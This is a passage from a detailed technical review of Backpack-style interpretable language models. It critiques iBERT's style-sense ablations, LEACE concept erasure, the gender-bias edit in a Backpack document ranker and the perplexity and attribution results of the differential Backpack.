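The ablation table gives the average distances before and after each removal as well as the percentages, so the changes can also be calculated from the average distances. The "published" columns below contain the average percentages from Anand and colleagues. The "from means" columns show the fall in the average distance divided by the original average distance.

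| Sense removed | Target distance | Published | From means | Non-target distance | Published | From means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 → 0.459 | 38.5% | 43% | 0.405 → 0.278 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.725 → 0.321 | 58.0% | 56% | 0.390 → 0.250 | 15.2% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.563 → 0.310 | 40.4% | 45% | 0.412 → 0.299 | −2.2% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.333 → 0.469 | 65.7% | 65% | 0.414 → 0.324 | −4.3% | 22% |
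| 4 | 0.336 → 0.168 | 46.3% | 50% | 0.392 → 0.232 | 7.7% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.326 → 0.237 | 26.1% | 27% | 0.452 → 0.271 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.531 → 0.395 | 25.5% | 26% | 0.403 → 0.272 | −10.7% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.353 → 0.328 | 7.0% | 7% | 0.488 → 0.347 | −2.6% | 29% |

The two calculations roughly agree for the target styles but differ completely for the others. The average non-target distance falls by 22% to 41%, depending on the sense. For senses 5, 6 and 7 it falls more than the target distance does, and for sense 4 the two fall by almost the same absolute amount (0.160 and 0.168).

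Both calculations can be right, because the published percentages are averages of signed changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a sense reduces one non-target distance from 1.00 to 0.60 and increases another from 0.10 to 0.14. The changes are −40% and +40%, so their average is zero, but the average distance has fallen by 33%, from 0.55 to 0.37. When percentage changes are averaged, a small rise in a short distance can cancel out a large fall in a long one.

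The published numbers imply that such cancelling occurred. A cosine distance can't exceed 2, so if no distance had grown, an average fall of 1.2% for sense 0 could have lowered the average distance by at most 0.024. The average distance fell by 0.127. If both columns average over the same comparisons, some non-target distances must have grown while others shrank. The same reasoning applies to every sense except sense 1. The near-zero averages don't show that the other styles were unaffected. Averaging the absolute sizes of the changes would have been more informative. The preprint defines a measure of the largest fall on any other style but gives no values for it, and the published paper omits the measure.

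However, a large non-target change doesn't necessarily mean that the edit damaged other styles. According to the formula, the test for sarcasm after an emoji edit measures how far the edited emoji texts are from the average non-sarcastic text. That average text contains few emojis, so even a perfect emoji edit would reduce this non-target distance. The table's caption could instead mean that the non-target columns measure how far texts in other styles are from their own opposites. In that case, the falls of 22% to 41% would be a real loss of separation. A clearer test would remove the emoji sense from sarcastic sentences and their non-sarcastic paraphrases, then check whether the two are still as easy to tell apart.

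Anand and colleagues also seem to misread the minus signs. They write that removing senses 6 and 7 "harms separation" among other styles, and suggest that these senses carry general meaning as well. But a negative change in their formula means that the distance grew. Their reading would also apply to sense 3, which has a more negative value (−4.3%) than sense 7 (−2.6%), but they don't mention it.

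The results for senses 1, 2 and 3 still favour the target styles by a clear margin, and sense 3 has the largest effect even though it is poor at detecting lower case. Both can be true because a probe can use a tiny but consistent difference, while cosine distance depends mostly on the largest differences. Sense 3 might move lower-case texts further in the embedding space than sense 7 does, but less reliably. Anyone choosing a sense to edit would therefore do better to rely on measured effects than on probe scores.

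The size of these falls is hard to judge without knowing how far texts that lack a style typically are from their own centroid. If that distance were about 0.4, the edited texts for sense 3, at 0.469, would be nearly indistinguishable from texts that lack the style, but if it were 0.1, much of the style would remain.

### The pictures

Three diagrams show the edits for individual styles using t-SNE, a method designed to draw vectors with many dimensions as points on a page while keeping close neighbours together. In each, the edited texts move towards the texts without the style. Removing sense 1 cuts this distance by 84% for text emoticons, removing sense 4 cuts it by 67% for nominalizations, and removing sense 7 cuts it by 70% for lower case.

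The last of these conflicts with the tables, which assign lower case to sense 3. Removing sense 3 reduced the distances for lower case and misspellings by 65.7% on average. Since neither distance can fall by more than 100%, the lower-case distance must have fallen by at least 31%. Removing either sense 3 or sense 7 therefore takes away a good part of what distinguishes lower-case texts, so neither sense isolates lower case. Sense 7 also has ten times as much effect on lower case as on determiners and certainty, the two styles it supposedly represents.

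Two more diagrams serve as a control. Anand and colleagues remove senses 0 and 2 in turn, neither of which they associate with all upper case, and the texts in capitals remain well apart from the others. The claim needs this kind of comparison, but upper case is an easy test. Every sense can detect it with a score of at least 0.9167, so removing one of the eight is unlikely to make the two groups merge. Anand and colleagues recommend treating the diagrams as qualitative, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably.

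### The same edit in a dense encoder

Anand and colleagues write that this kind of intervention is "infeasible in dense encoders". Dense encoders have no senses to switch off, but people have been removing particular properties from their embeddings for years, usually by finding the directions in the space associated with the property.

One current method is LEACE. It takes a collection of embeddings *x* with labels *c*, for example 1 for texts with emojis and 0 for texts without. It then finds the matrix *P* that solves

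$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Px-x\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Cov}(Px,\,c)=0$$

The constraint removes every linear relationship between the embedding and the label, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the data used for fitting. The first part makes the edit as small as possible. For a property with two values, the edit changes the embedding along only one direction. Removing a sense from iBERT is a much coarser edit because it deletes one of the eight vectors that add up to the embedding.

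In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's language or source from the embeddings of ten trained models. In one test, a model had to match German summaries of Swiss court cases with the Italian versions. The largest of the three E5 models ranked the right summary first 17.5% of the time before the edit and 82.6% afterwards. The edits did not hurt the performance of the two models they tested on unrelated search and similarity benchmarks.

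LEACE needs labelled examples, and so does iBERT, because someone has to find out which sense goes with which style. Anand and colleagues already had the labelled sentence pairs and a dense baseline trained on them, so they could have run LEACE on the baseline for all 40 styles and compared the target and non-target changes. They didn't, and Fan and colleagues tested only language and source, so nobody knows which approach edits style more precisely.

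Kiepura, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a fuller set of controls in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* They too removed language and source, and they note that they did not study writing style. After each edit, they trained new probes on the edited embeddings of documents they had not used for fitting. On Swiss court summaries in three languages, LEACE reduced a linear probe's score for language from 0.999 to 0.577, where 0.5 is guessing, but a non-linear probe still scored 0.923. Even an edit designed to remove a property can therefore leave most of it recoverable. iBERT has not been tested this way after the removal of a sense.

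Their control with random directions is even more relevant. One of their edits, which used 32 directions from a sparse autoencoder, raised the share of searches with the matching summary among the top ten results from 49% to 91%. An edit that used random directions and moved the embeddings about as far also reached 91%, so the improvement in search is not evidence that the autoencoder had found the right directions. The learned directions were better only at hiding the language, with a linear probe score of 0.616, against 0.781 for the random directions.

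The equivalent for iBERT would be to remove a random part of the embedding the size of one sense, or to remove each of the eight senses for each of the 40 styles and publish all 320 results. The second would be easy because the training code has a setting for scaling any sense. If sense 0 isolated emojis, removing it would affect emoji texts much more than removing sense 5 would. The published table can't show this because it reports the effect of removing each sense only on its own group and on an average of all the others.

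The last missing test is of practical use. In the appendix, Anand and colleagues suggest removing senses to keep a classifier from relying on sarcasm or punctuation, or to make search results match a user's tone, but they don't try either. Kiepura and colleagues applied edits fitted on one collection to legal search tasks that the edits weren't designed for. Edits that changed little had small effects, while the autoencoder edits lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.007 to 0.020. Removing an eighth of the parts of an embedding may well do similar harm, and cosine distances between styles wouldn't show it.

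### Sharper pooling and the role of style labels

Anand and colleagues report a trade-off between editing and accuracy. They found that top-sense pooling, which keeps only one sense per text, gave the most specialised senses and the most effective edits, while mean pooling gave the least. But top-sense pooling did worst at classifying styles after training on the GPT-4 pairs. They publish editing results only for the τ = 10 version, so readers can't check the editing comparison against published results.

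More effective edits under top-sense pooling would be weak evidence of specialisation, even if numbers supported them. If an embedding consists of one sense, removing that sense replaces the entire embedding, whatever the sense represents. Users would also face an awkward trade-off, because mean pooling gives the cleanest split of a similarity score, but its embeddings are, according to the authors, the hardest to edit by removing a sense.

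They are more cautious about the architecture itself. They write that it separates styles only with good supervision, such as the GPT-4 pairs, and that the senses became less specialised when they trained iBERT on triplets of Reddit authors instead. This seems plausible, since nothing in that training rewards a model for separating humour from punctuation. But as evidence they cite a sharp drop in the SoC score, which measures the whole embedding rather than individual senses, and they publish no probe or ablation results for the author-trained model.

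If they are right, the sense labels depend on the training data as much as on the design. Backpack language models developed senses with fairly consistent roles from predicting text alone, but those roles concerned how words relate to each other. To get senses for particular styles, iBERT apparently needed thousands of examples contrasting them. The dense baseline learned from the same examples and did almost as well on SoC, so it may have directions for the styles that are just as easy to remove.

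## Turning down gendered senses in a document ranker

Anand and colleagues suggested removing senses to improve search results but didn't try it. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, tried a similar edit on the original Backpack. They made the 170-million-parameter language model into a ranker, which scores how well a passage answers a search query, and turned down two of its 16 sense indices to make the results lean less towards men. The work was presented at ECIR 2026, a European conference on information retrieval.

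### From language model to ranker

The language model's last step compares its output vector with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. Afzali and colleagues replace this step with a small network that returns a single relevance score. They don't say which position's output they feed into the network, but the last position is the natural choice in a left-to-right model, because only its output can depend on the whole text.

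The ranker was trained on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real Bing search queries. For each query, a softmax turns the candidate passages' scores into shares, and training increases the relevant passage's share. In the test of ranking quality, BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the query words they contain, first picks 100 passages, and the Backpack then reorders them.

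### Choosing two senses and scaling them

The ranker has no output vocabulary, so a sense lens can't show what a sense adds to its score. Afzali and colleagues compare sense vectors with each other instead. They take pairs of words that differ in gender, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", and average the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors for each sense index:

$$s_\ell = \text{average over pairs } (a,b) \text{ of } \cos\big(C(a)_\ell,\ C(b)_\ell\big)$$

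If the similarities for a sense are −0.3 and −0.1 for these two pairs, its score is −0.2. They treat the lowest scores as the most sensitive to gender, because the vectors of "he" and "she" then point in nearly opposite directions. The two lowest-scoring senses get a factor λ below 1 in the weighted sum, and the other 14 keep a factor of 1:

$$\tilde o_i = \sum_j \sum_\ell m_\ell\, \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad m_\ell = \lambda \text{ for the two chosen senses, otherwise } 1$$

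Setting λ = 0.5 halves the gendered senses' contributions to the sum. This requires no retraining, so a search engine could change λ from one query to the next.

A low similarity shows that a sense separates "man" from "woman", but gender may not be the reason. For example, sense 3 of the original Backpack predicts likely next pieces of text, and "man" and "woman" could have different continuations for reasons other than gender. Running the same calculation on pairs like "red" and "blue" would show whether a sense separates most words. Afzali and colleagues don't report such a check. They also don't say which two senses they chose, so we don't know whether they included sense 10, which Hewitt and colleagues removed from profession nouns to reduce pronoun bias.

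The new edit is also much broader than that one. It scales two senses of every word in the text, including words that have nothing to do with gender. The same sense index may not work for all words, since it didn't in Sun and Hewitt's Chinese Backpack.

### What RaB and ARaB measure

The bias measures come from *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020). Each passage gets a male and a female magnitude, each based on a list of words for that gender. In the term-frequency version, the magnitude is the sum of the logarithms of the words' counts. In the Boolean version, it is 1 if any word on the list appears and 0 otherwise. Rank Bias (RaB) is the average of male minus female magnitude over the top *t* passages, so a positive value means the results lean male. Average Rank Bias (ARaB) averages RaB over the top one, the top two and so on up to the top *t*, which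 gives more weight to the first results.

Suppose a query returns these three passages:

| Rank | Gendered words | Term frequency: male − female | RaB down to this rank | Boolean: male − female | RaB down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "he" four times | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "she" twice | −0.69 | 0.35 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | "he" once | 0 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.33 |

With term frequencies, RaB at cut-off 3 is 0.23 and ARaB is about 0.65. If the first two passages trade places, RaB stays at 0.23 but ARaB falls to −0.04. The third passage adds nothing to the term-frequency version because it has a single "he", and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

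Rekabsaz and Schedl compute a ranker's RaB by averaging over 1,765 queries that human annotators judged to have no gendered content, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". Positive and negative values cancel, so a ranker that returned only documents about men for queries about engineers and only documents about women for queries about nurses could score zero. RaB therefore measures an overall lean towards one gender and can miss stereotyping entirely. Rekabsaz and Schedl note that it doesn't account for how bias is distributed over queries or correct for the imbalance already in the collection.

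Rekabsaz and Schedl's word lists have 32 entries per gender. Afzali and colleagues print only three: "she", "woman" and "her" against "he", "man" and "him". These lists may be abbreviated, since Rekabsaz and Schedl give the same six words as examples. If they are complete, "her book" counts as female but "his book" doesn't count as male, because "his" is not on the list. The printed formula also subtracts male from female, which would make every ranker in the results lean female. This is probably a mistake, because Rekabsaz and Schedl found that BM25 leaned male on the same queries.

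### The results

KNRM and ConvKNRM in this table are older neural rankers built on static word vectors. The bias columns are for cut-off 10.

| Ranker | MRR@10 | NDCG@10 | RaB, term frequency | ARaB, term frequency | RaB, Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.194 | 0.241 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| KNRM | 0.235 | 0.288 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.277 | 0.332 | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
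| GPT-2 | 0.316 | 0.384 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Backpack, λ = 1 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.047 |
| Backpack, λ = 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.039 |

MRR@10 is the average score across queries, where each query scores one divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or zero if the top ten contain none. NDCG@10 gives credit for every relevant passage in the top ten, with less for those ranked lower.

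The Backpack ranks better than GPT-2 both before and after the edit. Afzali and colleagues call the GPT-2 ranker "size-matched" without giving its size. If it is the standard model with 124 million parameters, it is only as large as the Transformer inside the Backpack. The Backpack's result is respectable for a model of this kind, though Rekabsaz and Schedl had already measured an MRR of 0.342 for a BERT ranker on part of the same query set.

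Halving the two senses lowers both bias measures by 10% to 17%, in both versions and at cut-offs of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The Boolean RaB, the easiest to interpret, is the share of top-ten passages with a male word minus the share with a female word. It falls from 4.7 to 3.9 percentage points, a net change of one passage for every 12 or 13 queries.

Readers can't tell how much of this is noise, because Afzali and colleagues report neither variation between queries nor repeated training runs. If the Boolean scores of single queries had a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 1,765 queries would have a standard error of 0.006, not much less than the drop of 0.008. Comparing the two settings query by query would be more precise and need no new experiments. The agreement between cut-offs doesn't help much, because the top 20 documents include the top 10.

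### Would any two senses have done?

The most important missing experiment is to turn down two senses chosen at random. Passages about people in this collection mention men more often than women, so any edit that ranks such passages lower will tend to reduce RaB, even if the ranker treats men and women alike. The control with random directions by Kiepura and colleagues shows that this concern is plausible.

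Skianis and colleagues point out that damaging a model can always reduce its measured bias, so they report a measure of damage next to each bias score. Here ranking quality, measured by MRR, fell by only 2.7%, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But any loss suggests that the two senses also help to judge relevance, or that the final network performs worse on inputs unlike its training inputs.

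The bias results also leave out GPT-2, so we can't tell whether the Backpack ranker starts out more or less skewed than an ordinary Transformer, or whether a standard edit to GPT-2's embeddings would have worked as well.

The choice of measure also matters a great deal. In the experiments of Rekabsaz and Schedl, BERT rankers leaned male more than BM25 did. But in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) found a BERT ranker fairer than BM25 on nearly the same queries. They found this with two measures, one that scores how balanced each passage is and another that compares the exposure of male and female words over the whole list.

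Abolghasemi and colleagues also tested the rankers themselves by swapping the gendered words throughout the collection ("he" for "she", "son" for "daughter"), rerunning the same queries and measuring how much the two rankings overlapped. BM25 produced the most biased lists by their measures, yet its rankings changed the least. This makes sense, since BM25 only counts query words and mostly reproduces the imbalance of the collection. The swap would also be a good test for λ. If the two senses carry gender, halving them should make the Backpack's rankings change less after the swap.

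*Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) criticises word-count measures for oversimplifying bias. Its co-author Mohammad Aliannejadi also worked on the Backpack ranker. In one example, a passage about a boy at a clinic mentions "his mother" and "her sons", so a word count treats it as balanced although the patient is male. On 893 passages labelled by people, a word-based neutrality score agreed with the human labels at 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best language model reached 0.57, but several combinations of model and prompt did worse than the word count.

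### The sum is no longer the score

Reweighting the senses gives an exact new output vector, but Afzali and colleagues then pass this vector through a two-layer network. Such networks normally have a non-linear step between the layers, so the relevance score is no longer a sum of sense contributions. Suppose a unit returns zero for inputs up to 1 and, for larger inputs, the amount above 1. If two senses contribute 0.8 and 0.6, the input is 1.4 and the unit returns 0.4. Removing either sense reduces the output to zero, so each seems responsible for the full 0.4, and the two contributions add up to 0.8, twice the actual output.

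When Skianis and colleagues added a similar network to a Backpack language model, the sense contributions missed the model's logits by about two thirds. No one has measured this error for the ranker. The edit also lacks the guarantee behind the 2023 intervention that removing a sense pushes every prediction in the same direction, so halving a sense in the ranker could raise one passage's score and lower another's.

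A single linear layer would have kept the sum exact. The paper also describes a final sigmoid, which maps the score to between 0 and 1, but this wouldn't have affected the ranking because a sigmoid preserves the order of the scores. Afzali and colleagues don't test how much accuracy the second layer adds.

### Finding gender in ordinary retrievers

Researchers can also find the parts of ordinary search models that respond to gender, though it takes more work. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) studied five dense retrievers, which embed the query and the document separately and compare the embeddings. They used 118 queries with documents in male, female and neutral versions that differ only in their gendered words. One document, for example, explains why nursing is a great career choice for women, for men or for "you".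 The neutral versions tended to score highest, and the male versions tended to score higher than the female ones.

To find the source of these differences, they ran a model on two versions of a document, copied an internal vector from one run into the other, and measured how much the score changed. Copying the gendered word's vector changed the score even before the first layer, so the input embeddings already carry the signal. The signal then reaches the final embedding mainly through a few attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) in the last two layers. In MiniLM, one of the five models, it was spread across more heads.

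Replacing the output of these heads with its average reduced the score differences between neutral and gendered versions overall, but not for some of the pairs with the largest differences. In those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". The heads therefore also help match query words, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they are general collection points rather than a circuit for gender.

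Chen and colleagues then tried to steer the models by adding the average difference between male and female versions, multiplied by a factor from −5 to 5. Adding it at the late heads shifted the scores towards women or men, depending on the sign. Adding it to the input embedding of the gendered word shrank the gap with either sign, which they say could be the effect of noise. The Backpack result could also be the effect of noise, since λ was only reduced and never increased.

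The Backpack makes the first part of this search easier, because anyone can compare its sense vectors without running the model on pairs of documents. But the Transformer that computes the mixing weights has its own attention heads. If it responds differently to "he" and "she", the weights will differ too, and λ doesn't change them. Researchers could measure how much of this gender sensitivity remains by comparing the ranker's scores for the male and female versions of Chen and colleagues' matched documents at λ = 1 and λ = 0.5. Afzali and colleagues measured how their edit affected ranking quality, which Chen and colleagues leave for future work.

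## The differential Backpack: negative weights, exact attribution and its cost

Afzali and colleagues could reduce the weight of a gendered sense, but they never reversed it. The other models described so far can't reverse a sense in normal use either, because a softmax produces only positive mixing weights. In November 2026, Skianis and colleagues removed this restriction with the differential Backpack, a language model whose mixing weights can be negative. Its output is still a weighted sum of fixed sense vectors, so a logit still splits exactly into parts. Their paper also has the most careful measurements so far of how much accuracy the sense-vector design loses.

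### Ignoring a sense and opposing it

Suppose one sense vector of "bank" raises the scores of words about rivers, and another raises those of words about finance. In a sentence about loans, a Backpack should give most weight to the finance sense, but the river sense still gets some. If, for example, the river sense's score for "water" is 3 and its weight is 0.1, it adds 0.3 to that word's logit. The context can shrink this contribution to almost nothing, but can't make it negative. A weight of −0.5 would subtract 1.5 from the logit.

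The differential Backpack gets negative weights by computing two softmaxes for each sense index, from separate queries and keys, and subtracting one from the other:

$$\alpha_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) - \lambda_\ell\, \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here *d*ₕ is the length of a query or key, and λ is a number that the model learns for each sense index. (It is unrelated to the λ in the document ranker.) Take three tokens, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from the first softmax and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 from the second. If λ = 0.5, the mixing weights are 0.65, 0.15 and −0.30. The mixing weights always add up to 1 − λ, which is 0.5 here. In the main model, λ started at 0.5 and rose to an average of 0.85 by the end of training.

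The formula comes from *Differential Transformer* (2024), which uses it in every attention layer of an ordinary language model. If both softmaxes give irrelevant tokens similar small weights, the subtraction removes them, much as noise-cancelling headphones remove background noise. The original version also rescales the result of each subtraction to a standard length. Skianis and colleagues leave this step out of the sense layer because the rescaling factor would depend on all the sense vectors at once, and the contributions would no longer simply add up. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also drops the step, because it could magnify an output about 90 times in a text of 8,192 tokens, which made training unstable.

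Negative weights should matter more in a Backpack than in a Transformer. A Transformer's attention head multiplies its inputs by learned matrices, which can reverse a vector's sign, and later layers can combine the results. A Backpack only compares the weighted sum with the vocabulary. Consistent with this, differential attention hardly changed a 70-million-parameter Transformer (perplexity 21.00 instead of 21.09), and adding it to the Transformer inside a differential Backpack made the model worse.

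### Reaching past a sense vector

For example, suppose each word has one sense and the input has two tokens, with sense vectors *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). A softmax Backpack can only output points on the line segment between them. The point 1.5*u* − 0.5*v*, or (1.5, −0.5), gives *v* a negative weight and lies on the same line beyond *u*. The closest a softmax Backpack can get to it is *u*, at a distance of 0.71.

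Larger sense vectors would stretch the segment, but they would also change the output for each token on its own. Skianis and colleagues use this to prove a strict separation for models with one sense per word. Suppose *u* and *v* are perpendicular and of length one. The model must output *u* when the text contains only the first token, *v* when it contains only the second, and (1 + *s*)*u* − *sv* when it contains both, for some positive *s*. Then

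$$\text{softmax: squared error} \ge 2s^2, \qquad \text{differential: error } 0 \text{ if and only if } \lambda \ge \frac{s}{1+s}$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. For a single token the only weight is 1 − λ, so the differential model has to store *u*/(1 − λ) as the sense vector to get *u* out. To reach the target for both tokens, it then needs a weight of −(1 − λ)*s* on the second. No weight can go below −λ, which gives the condition. For 1.5*u* − 0.5*v* the threshold is λ = 1/3. With λ = 0.5, the stored vectors are 2*u* and 2*v*, and weights of 0.75 and −0.25 hit the target exactly.

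With more senses per word, a softmax Backpack can imitate subtraction, because sense vectors can have negative coordinates even though weights can't be negative. For example, each token's sense 0 can be 1.5 times its target vector, and its sense 1 can be −0.5 times that vector. For a single token, the two add up to the target vector. For two tokens with target vectors *u* and *v*, if all of sense 0's weight is on the first token and all of sense 1's weight is on the second, the output is 1.5*u* − 0.5*v*.

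Skianis and colleagues trained small models on this task with six tokens. The table gives the squared error on the two-token output:

| Senses per word | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Differential | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

The error for one sense is below the theoretical 0.5 because the single-token outputs also drifted a little during training. With two senses, a softmax solution exists, but training didn't find it. Ye and colleagues assume something similar about ordinary attention, where two heads could in theory learn to subtract, but two sets of parameters would have to become exact negatives of each other.

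The toy result is a poor guide to real language models, though. In the toy task the difference has vanished by 16 senses, but signed weights help language modelling most at that number. In short training runs they lowered perplexity by 3.8% with 4 senses, 5.0% with 16 and 3.4% with 64. Skianis and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't explain this pattern. The theorem also doesn't cover senses with λ above 1, which subtract more than they add. With 4 senses the average λ rose above 1, and some senses reached 2.15. Forcing λ below 1 raised perplexity by 0.32.

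### The price in perplexity

The main comparison uses models of about 70 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The Backpacks have 16 senses per word. The network that generates the sense vectors has about as many parameters as six Transformer layers, so at this size a Backpack has 8 layers and the plain Transformer has 14.

Perplexity was 21.09 for the Transformer, 24.60 for the softmax Backpack and 23.52 for the differential Backpack. Signed weights therefore cut the gap to the Transformer by 31%, from 3.51 to 2.43. The two Backpack figures are averages over three training runs that varied by about 0.1 or less, so the difference between them isn't noise.

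To find out where the rest of the gap comes from, Skianis and colleagues changed only the rule for combining senses. They also trained an 8-layer Transformer, which has the same depth as the one inside the Backpack. The last column compares the sum of the contributions with the model's actual logits:

| Rule for the weights | Perplexity | Error of the split |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one token per sense | 31.58 | rounding only |
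| Any numbers, no constraint | 26.67 | rounding only |
| Cog Attention (signed) | 24.72 | rounding only |
| Softmax | 24.60 | rounding only |
| Softmax, then a non-linear network | 23.97 | 67% |
| Difference of softmaxes | 23.52 | rounding only |
| Difference, then a non-linear network | 23.09 | 66% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 23.38 | no split |
| Transformer, 14 layers | 21.09 | no split |

Unconstrained weights can do everything that softmax weights can, so their poor score must be because they are harder to train. Cog Attention also produces negative weights, by taking a softmax over the absolute values of the scores and then restoring their signs. About 39% of its weight was negative, but it did no better than softmax, so the form of the subtraction matters too.

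Three controls together make it likely that most of the improvement comes from the subtraction itself and not from the extra parameters. Adding the two softmaxes instead of subtracting them gave 28% of the improvement, scaling a single softmax by a learned factor gave 9%, and fixing λ at zero gave 5%, which is within the variation between runs. Each control is a single run.

The differential Backpack's perplexity is 2.43 higher than the 14-layer Transformer's. Adding a non-linear network at the end lowers it by 0.43, so Skianis and colleagues conclude that only 18% of the gap is due to the linear readout. They attribute the other 82% to depth, because the sense dictionary takes up parameters that could have been used for more layers. Reducing the Transformer from 14 layers to 8 raises perplexity by 2.29 by itself, and the differential Backpack's perplexity is only 0.14 higher than the 8-layer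 Transformer's.

The two effects add up to 2.72, more than the gap they are supposed to explain, so they overlap and the percentages are not separate shares of that gap. The added network also receives only the finished sum. It removes the linear readout but still requires all information about a context to pass through weights on fixed vectors, and nobody has measured the effect of that requirement separately. The comparison at equal depth is more useful because it shows that the interface reduces prediction quality only a little if the model is given more parameters. The Backpack has 19 million more than the 8-layer Transformer but predicts no better.

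The second softmax used to produce signed weights adds less than 1% to the parameters but slows training by 12 to 16% compared with a softmax Backpack. The differential Backpack trains 22% more slowly than a Transformer of the same size at 70 million parameters and 15% more slowly at 350 million.

### At 170 and 350 million parameters

The larger models used OpenWebText, the training data of the original Backpack, though only about a quarter as much of it.

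| Parameters | Transformer | Softmax Backpack | Differential Backpack | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M (WikiText-103) | 21.09 | 24.60 | 23.52 | 4.4% |
| 170M | not reported | 23.84 | 23.15 | 2.9% |
| 350M | 18.02 | 20.48 | 19.96 | 2.5% |

The advantage of signed weights shrinks as models grow. At 350 million parameters, they close 21% of the gap, down from 31% in smaller models. It is unclear whether any advantage would remain at a billion parameters.

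These numbers also raise a doubt about the depth explanation. Because of its sense dictionary, the differential Backpack has six fewer layers than the Transformer at both sizes, with 8 instead of 14 at 70 million parameters and 18 instead of 24 at 350 million. If missing layers caused most of the perplexity gap, it should be noticeably smaller in the large model. The differential Backpack's perplexity was 11.5% above the Transformer's in the small model and 10.8% above it in the large one. This is only a hint, because the training texts differed and the 350-million-parameter results are single runs. An 18-layer Transformer would have tested the depth explanation, but Skianis and colleagues trained a depth-matched model only at the smallest size.

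A dictionary with several vectors for every word may also be an inefficient way to get an exact split. Skianis and colleagues suggest one large dictionary shared by all words as the next step. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs had already built something close to this, Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It has a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, plus a part for whatever the labels don't cover, and its logits are exact sums of the contributions. The concept layer takes up 4% of the 8 billion parameters. In their experiments, the loss in accuracy was small and did not grow as they increased training compute about a thousandfold. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These results are encouraging for exact splits in general,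 but they are not evidence that sense vectors would scale as well.

### Testing the attribution by removing parts

Skianis and colleagues checked the split at 300 positions in held-out text. Each part of the split is one sense of one token. At each position, they took the ten parts that contributed most to the logit of the correct next word, removed them one at a time, and compared the change in the logit with the contribution the split had assigned to that part.

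The predicted and actual changes agreed to about one part in a million for every linear rule in the ladder. A plain sum guarantees this agreement, so the result is mainly a check on the code. The test also holds the mixing weights fixed, so it can't explain their values. The comparison with the non-linear versions is more informative, because there the median contribution was wrong by 43 to 48% and the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.8. Adding a network that improves perplexity by only 0.43 therefore makes the contributions unreliable.

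They also removed all ten parts together, and then did the reverse and kept only those ten. These tests follow DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations. DeYoung and colleagues delete words from the input and run the model again, whereas Skianis and colleagues delete terms from the final sum. The table shows how far the log-probability of the correct word falls, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms):

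| Model | Top ten removed | Only top ten kept |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one token per sense | 5.97 | −0.27 (a rise) |
| Softmax | 3.49 | 1.43 |
| Softmax, then a non-linear network | 3.39 | 1.45 |
| Difference of softmaxes | 3.74 | 1.22 |
| Difference, then a non-linear network | 3.10 | 1.26 |
| Unconstrained | 1.14 | 4.88 |
| Ten random parts | 0.01 | 7.5 |

In the differential Backpack, removing the top ten parts cuts the probability of the right word to about a fortieth of its original value, while removing ten random parts lowers it by 1%. With only the top ten left, the word keeps about 30% of its probability. Halfway through a text of 512 tokens there are about 4,100 parts, so it's useful that just ten have such a large effect, since a person could read that many.

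Random parts are an easy comparison, however, because most of the 4,100 do almost nothing. The scores also fail to separate good attributions from bad ones. The versions with a non-linear network score nearly as well as the exact ones, even though their typical contribution is off by almost half, and the worst language model in the ladder has the best scores. These tests seem to measure how concentrated a prediction is. Such scores are also easy to inflate. In one experiment in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), randomly chosen explanations went from 0.05 to 0.65 on the removal test while the model's accuracy score stayed the same.

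### Sentence similarity

The most interesting result for anyone who wants embeddings rather than generated text is on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Skianis and colleagues averaged the model's outputs over each sentence, ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of their two averages, and compared that ranking with the human one. They did not train the model for this task.

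| Representation | 70M | 170M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Backpack, output | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.476 |
| Differential Backpack, output | 0.495 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| Transformer, last layer | 0.488 | not reported | 0.572 |

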